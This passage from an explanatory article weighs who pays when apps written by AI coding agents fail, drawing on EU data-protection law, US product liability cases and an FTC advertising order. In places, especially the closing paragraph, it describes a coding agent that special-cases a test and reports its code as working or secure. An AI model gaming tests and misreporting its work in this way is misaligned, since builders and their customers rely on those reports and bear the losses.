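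The controller must protect the data with security appropriate to the risk. If the data leaks, the studio must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless harm to people is unlikely. It must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high. To do this properly, the owner needs to know whose data leaked. Replit's table lists an app's own logs as the customer's responsibility, so an owner who never asked for logs may have no way of finding out.

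Customers can claim compensation for financial loss and for distress. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person's fear that criminals will misuse leaked data can count as damage, and that the data controller has to prove its security was appropriate. An owner who relied on the agent's word that the data was secure would have little proof. Records of her own checks, or a programmer's review, would help.

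A platform that hosts the data usually does so on the studio's behalf, which makes it a processor. Processors have their own security duties and can owe compensation for breaching them. It is an open question whether a platform breaches those duties when its agent writes a faulty access rule.

### Claims in the United States

The US has no single equivalent of the EU directive, and product liability is mostly state law. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product liability claims over a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The ruling came early in the case, which the parties later settled, and it binds no other court.

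The case also involved a death, but when a product causes only financial loss, US courts often reject claims for negligence or defective products and leave the customer to rely on the contract. The contract's liability caps would then limit what a builder could recover for a broken shop. There appears to be no published US ruling on who pays when an app written by a coding agent fails.

Advertising law is another way to hold a software seller responsible. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had marketed its software as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the output was as good as a human lawyer's work. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. A platform that advertised finished, secure apps without evidence might face a similar complaint, but one that only invites people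 without coding experience to use it is promising much less.

### Should the platform pay?

The builder decides what the app is for, what data it collects and whether to publish it. If the studio asks for health notes it doesn't need, the platform can hardly be blamed. *How to use Lovable responsibly*, a guide from freeCodeCamp, treats the AI's output as a starting point for review, and argues that people who create apps make decisions that can affect real people. Holding builders responsible also gives them a reason to be careful, and gives app users an obvious person to complain to.

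A $25 monthly subscription also can't cover unlimited damages for whatever a customer chooses to build. If platforms had to pay for every failure, they would probably raise prices or ban riskier projects, and people making harmless prototypes would bear some of the cost. Similarly, makers of spreadsheet software don't usually pay when a customer gets a formula wrong.

But a coding agent, unlike a spreadsheet, writes the code itself and then reports that it works. The platform chooses the model, writes the agent's instructions, runs the tests and holds the code. It can improve access rules for every project at once, while each builder would have to find and pay a programmer. Economists who study liability often argue for placing a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, which for an unprotected database is usually the platform.

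A platform can also spread losses that it fails to prevent. If one published app in 10,000 caused a loss of £10,000, sharing that loss equally would cost £1 per app instead of leaving one builder to pay it all. These figures are invented, and real losses could be much larger or more frequent. Insurance could also spread losses, if builders bought it and the insurer accepted software that nobody had reviewed.

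The argument for moving responsibility away from the builder is strongest for faults that she can't see and no business would want, such as a login that accepts any password. It is weaker for prices and cancellation rules, which she can state and test herself. Platforms could also refund charges for repairs that later proved false, though they would need to distinguish failed repairs from cases where the customer had changed her mind.

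Replit's table divides responsibility for the gamed waiting list between the customer and Replit. The customer has to state the business rules, and Replit has to write the code and provide the means to test it. If the owner stated that a class holds 12 people and the agent special-cased the test, she did her part. But the table also makes her responsible for verifying the code, so she still bears the loss.
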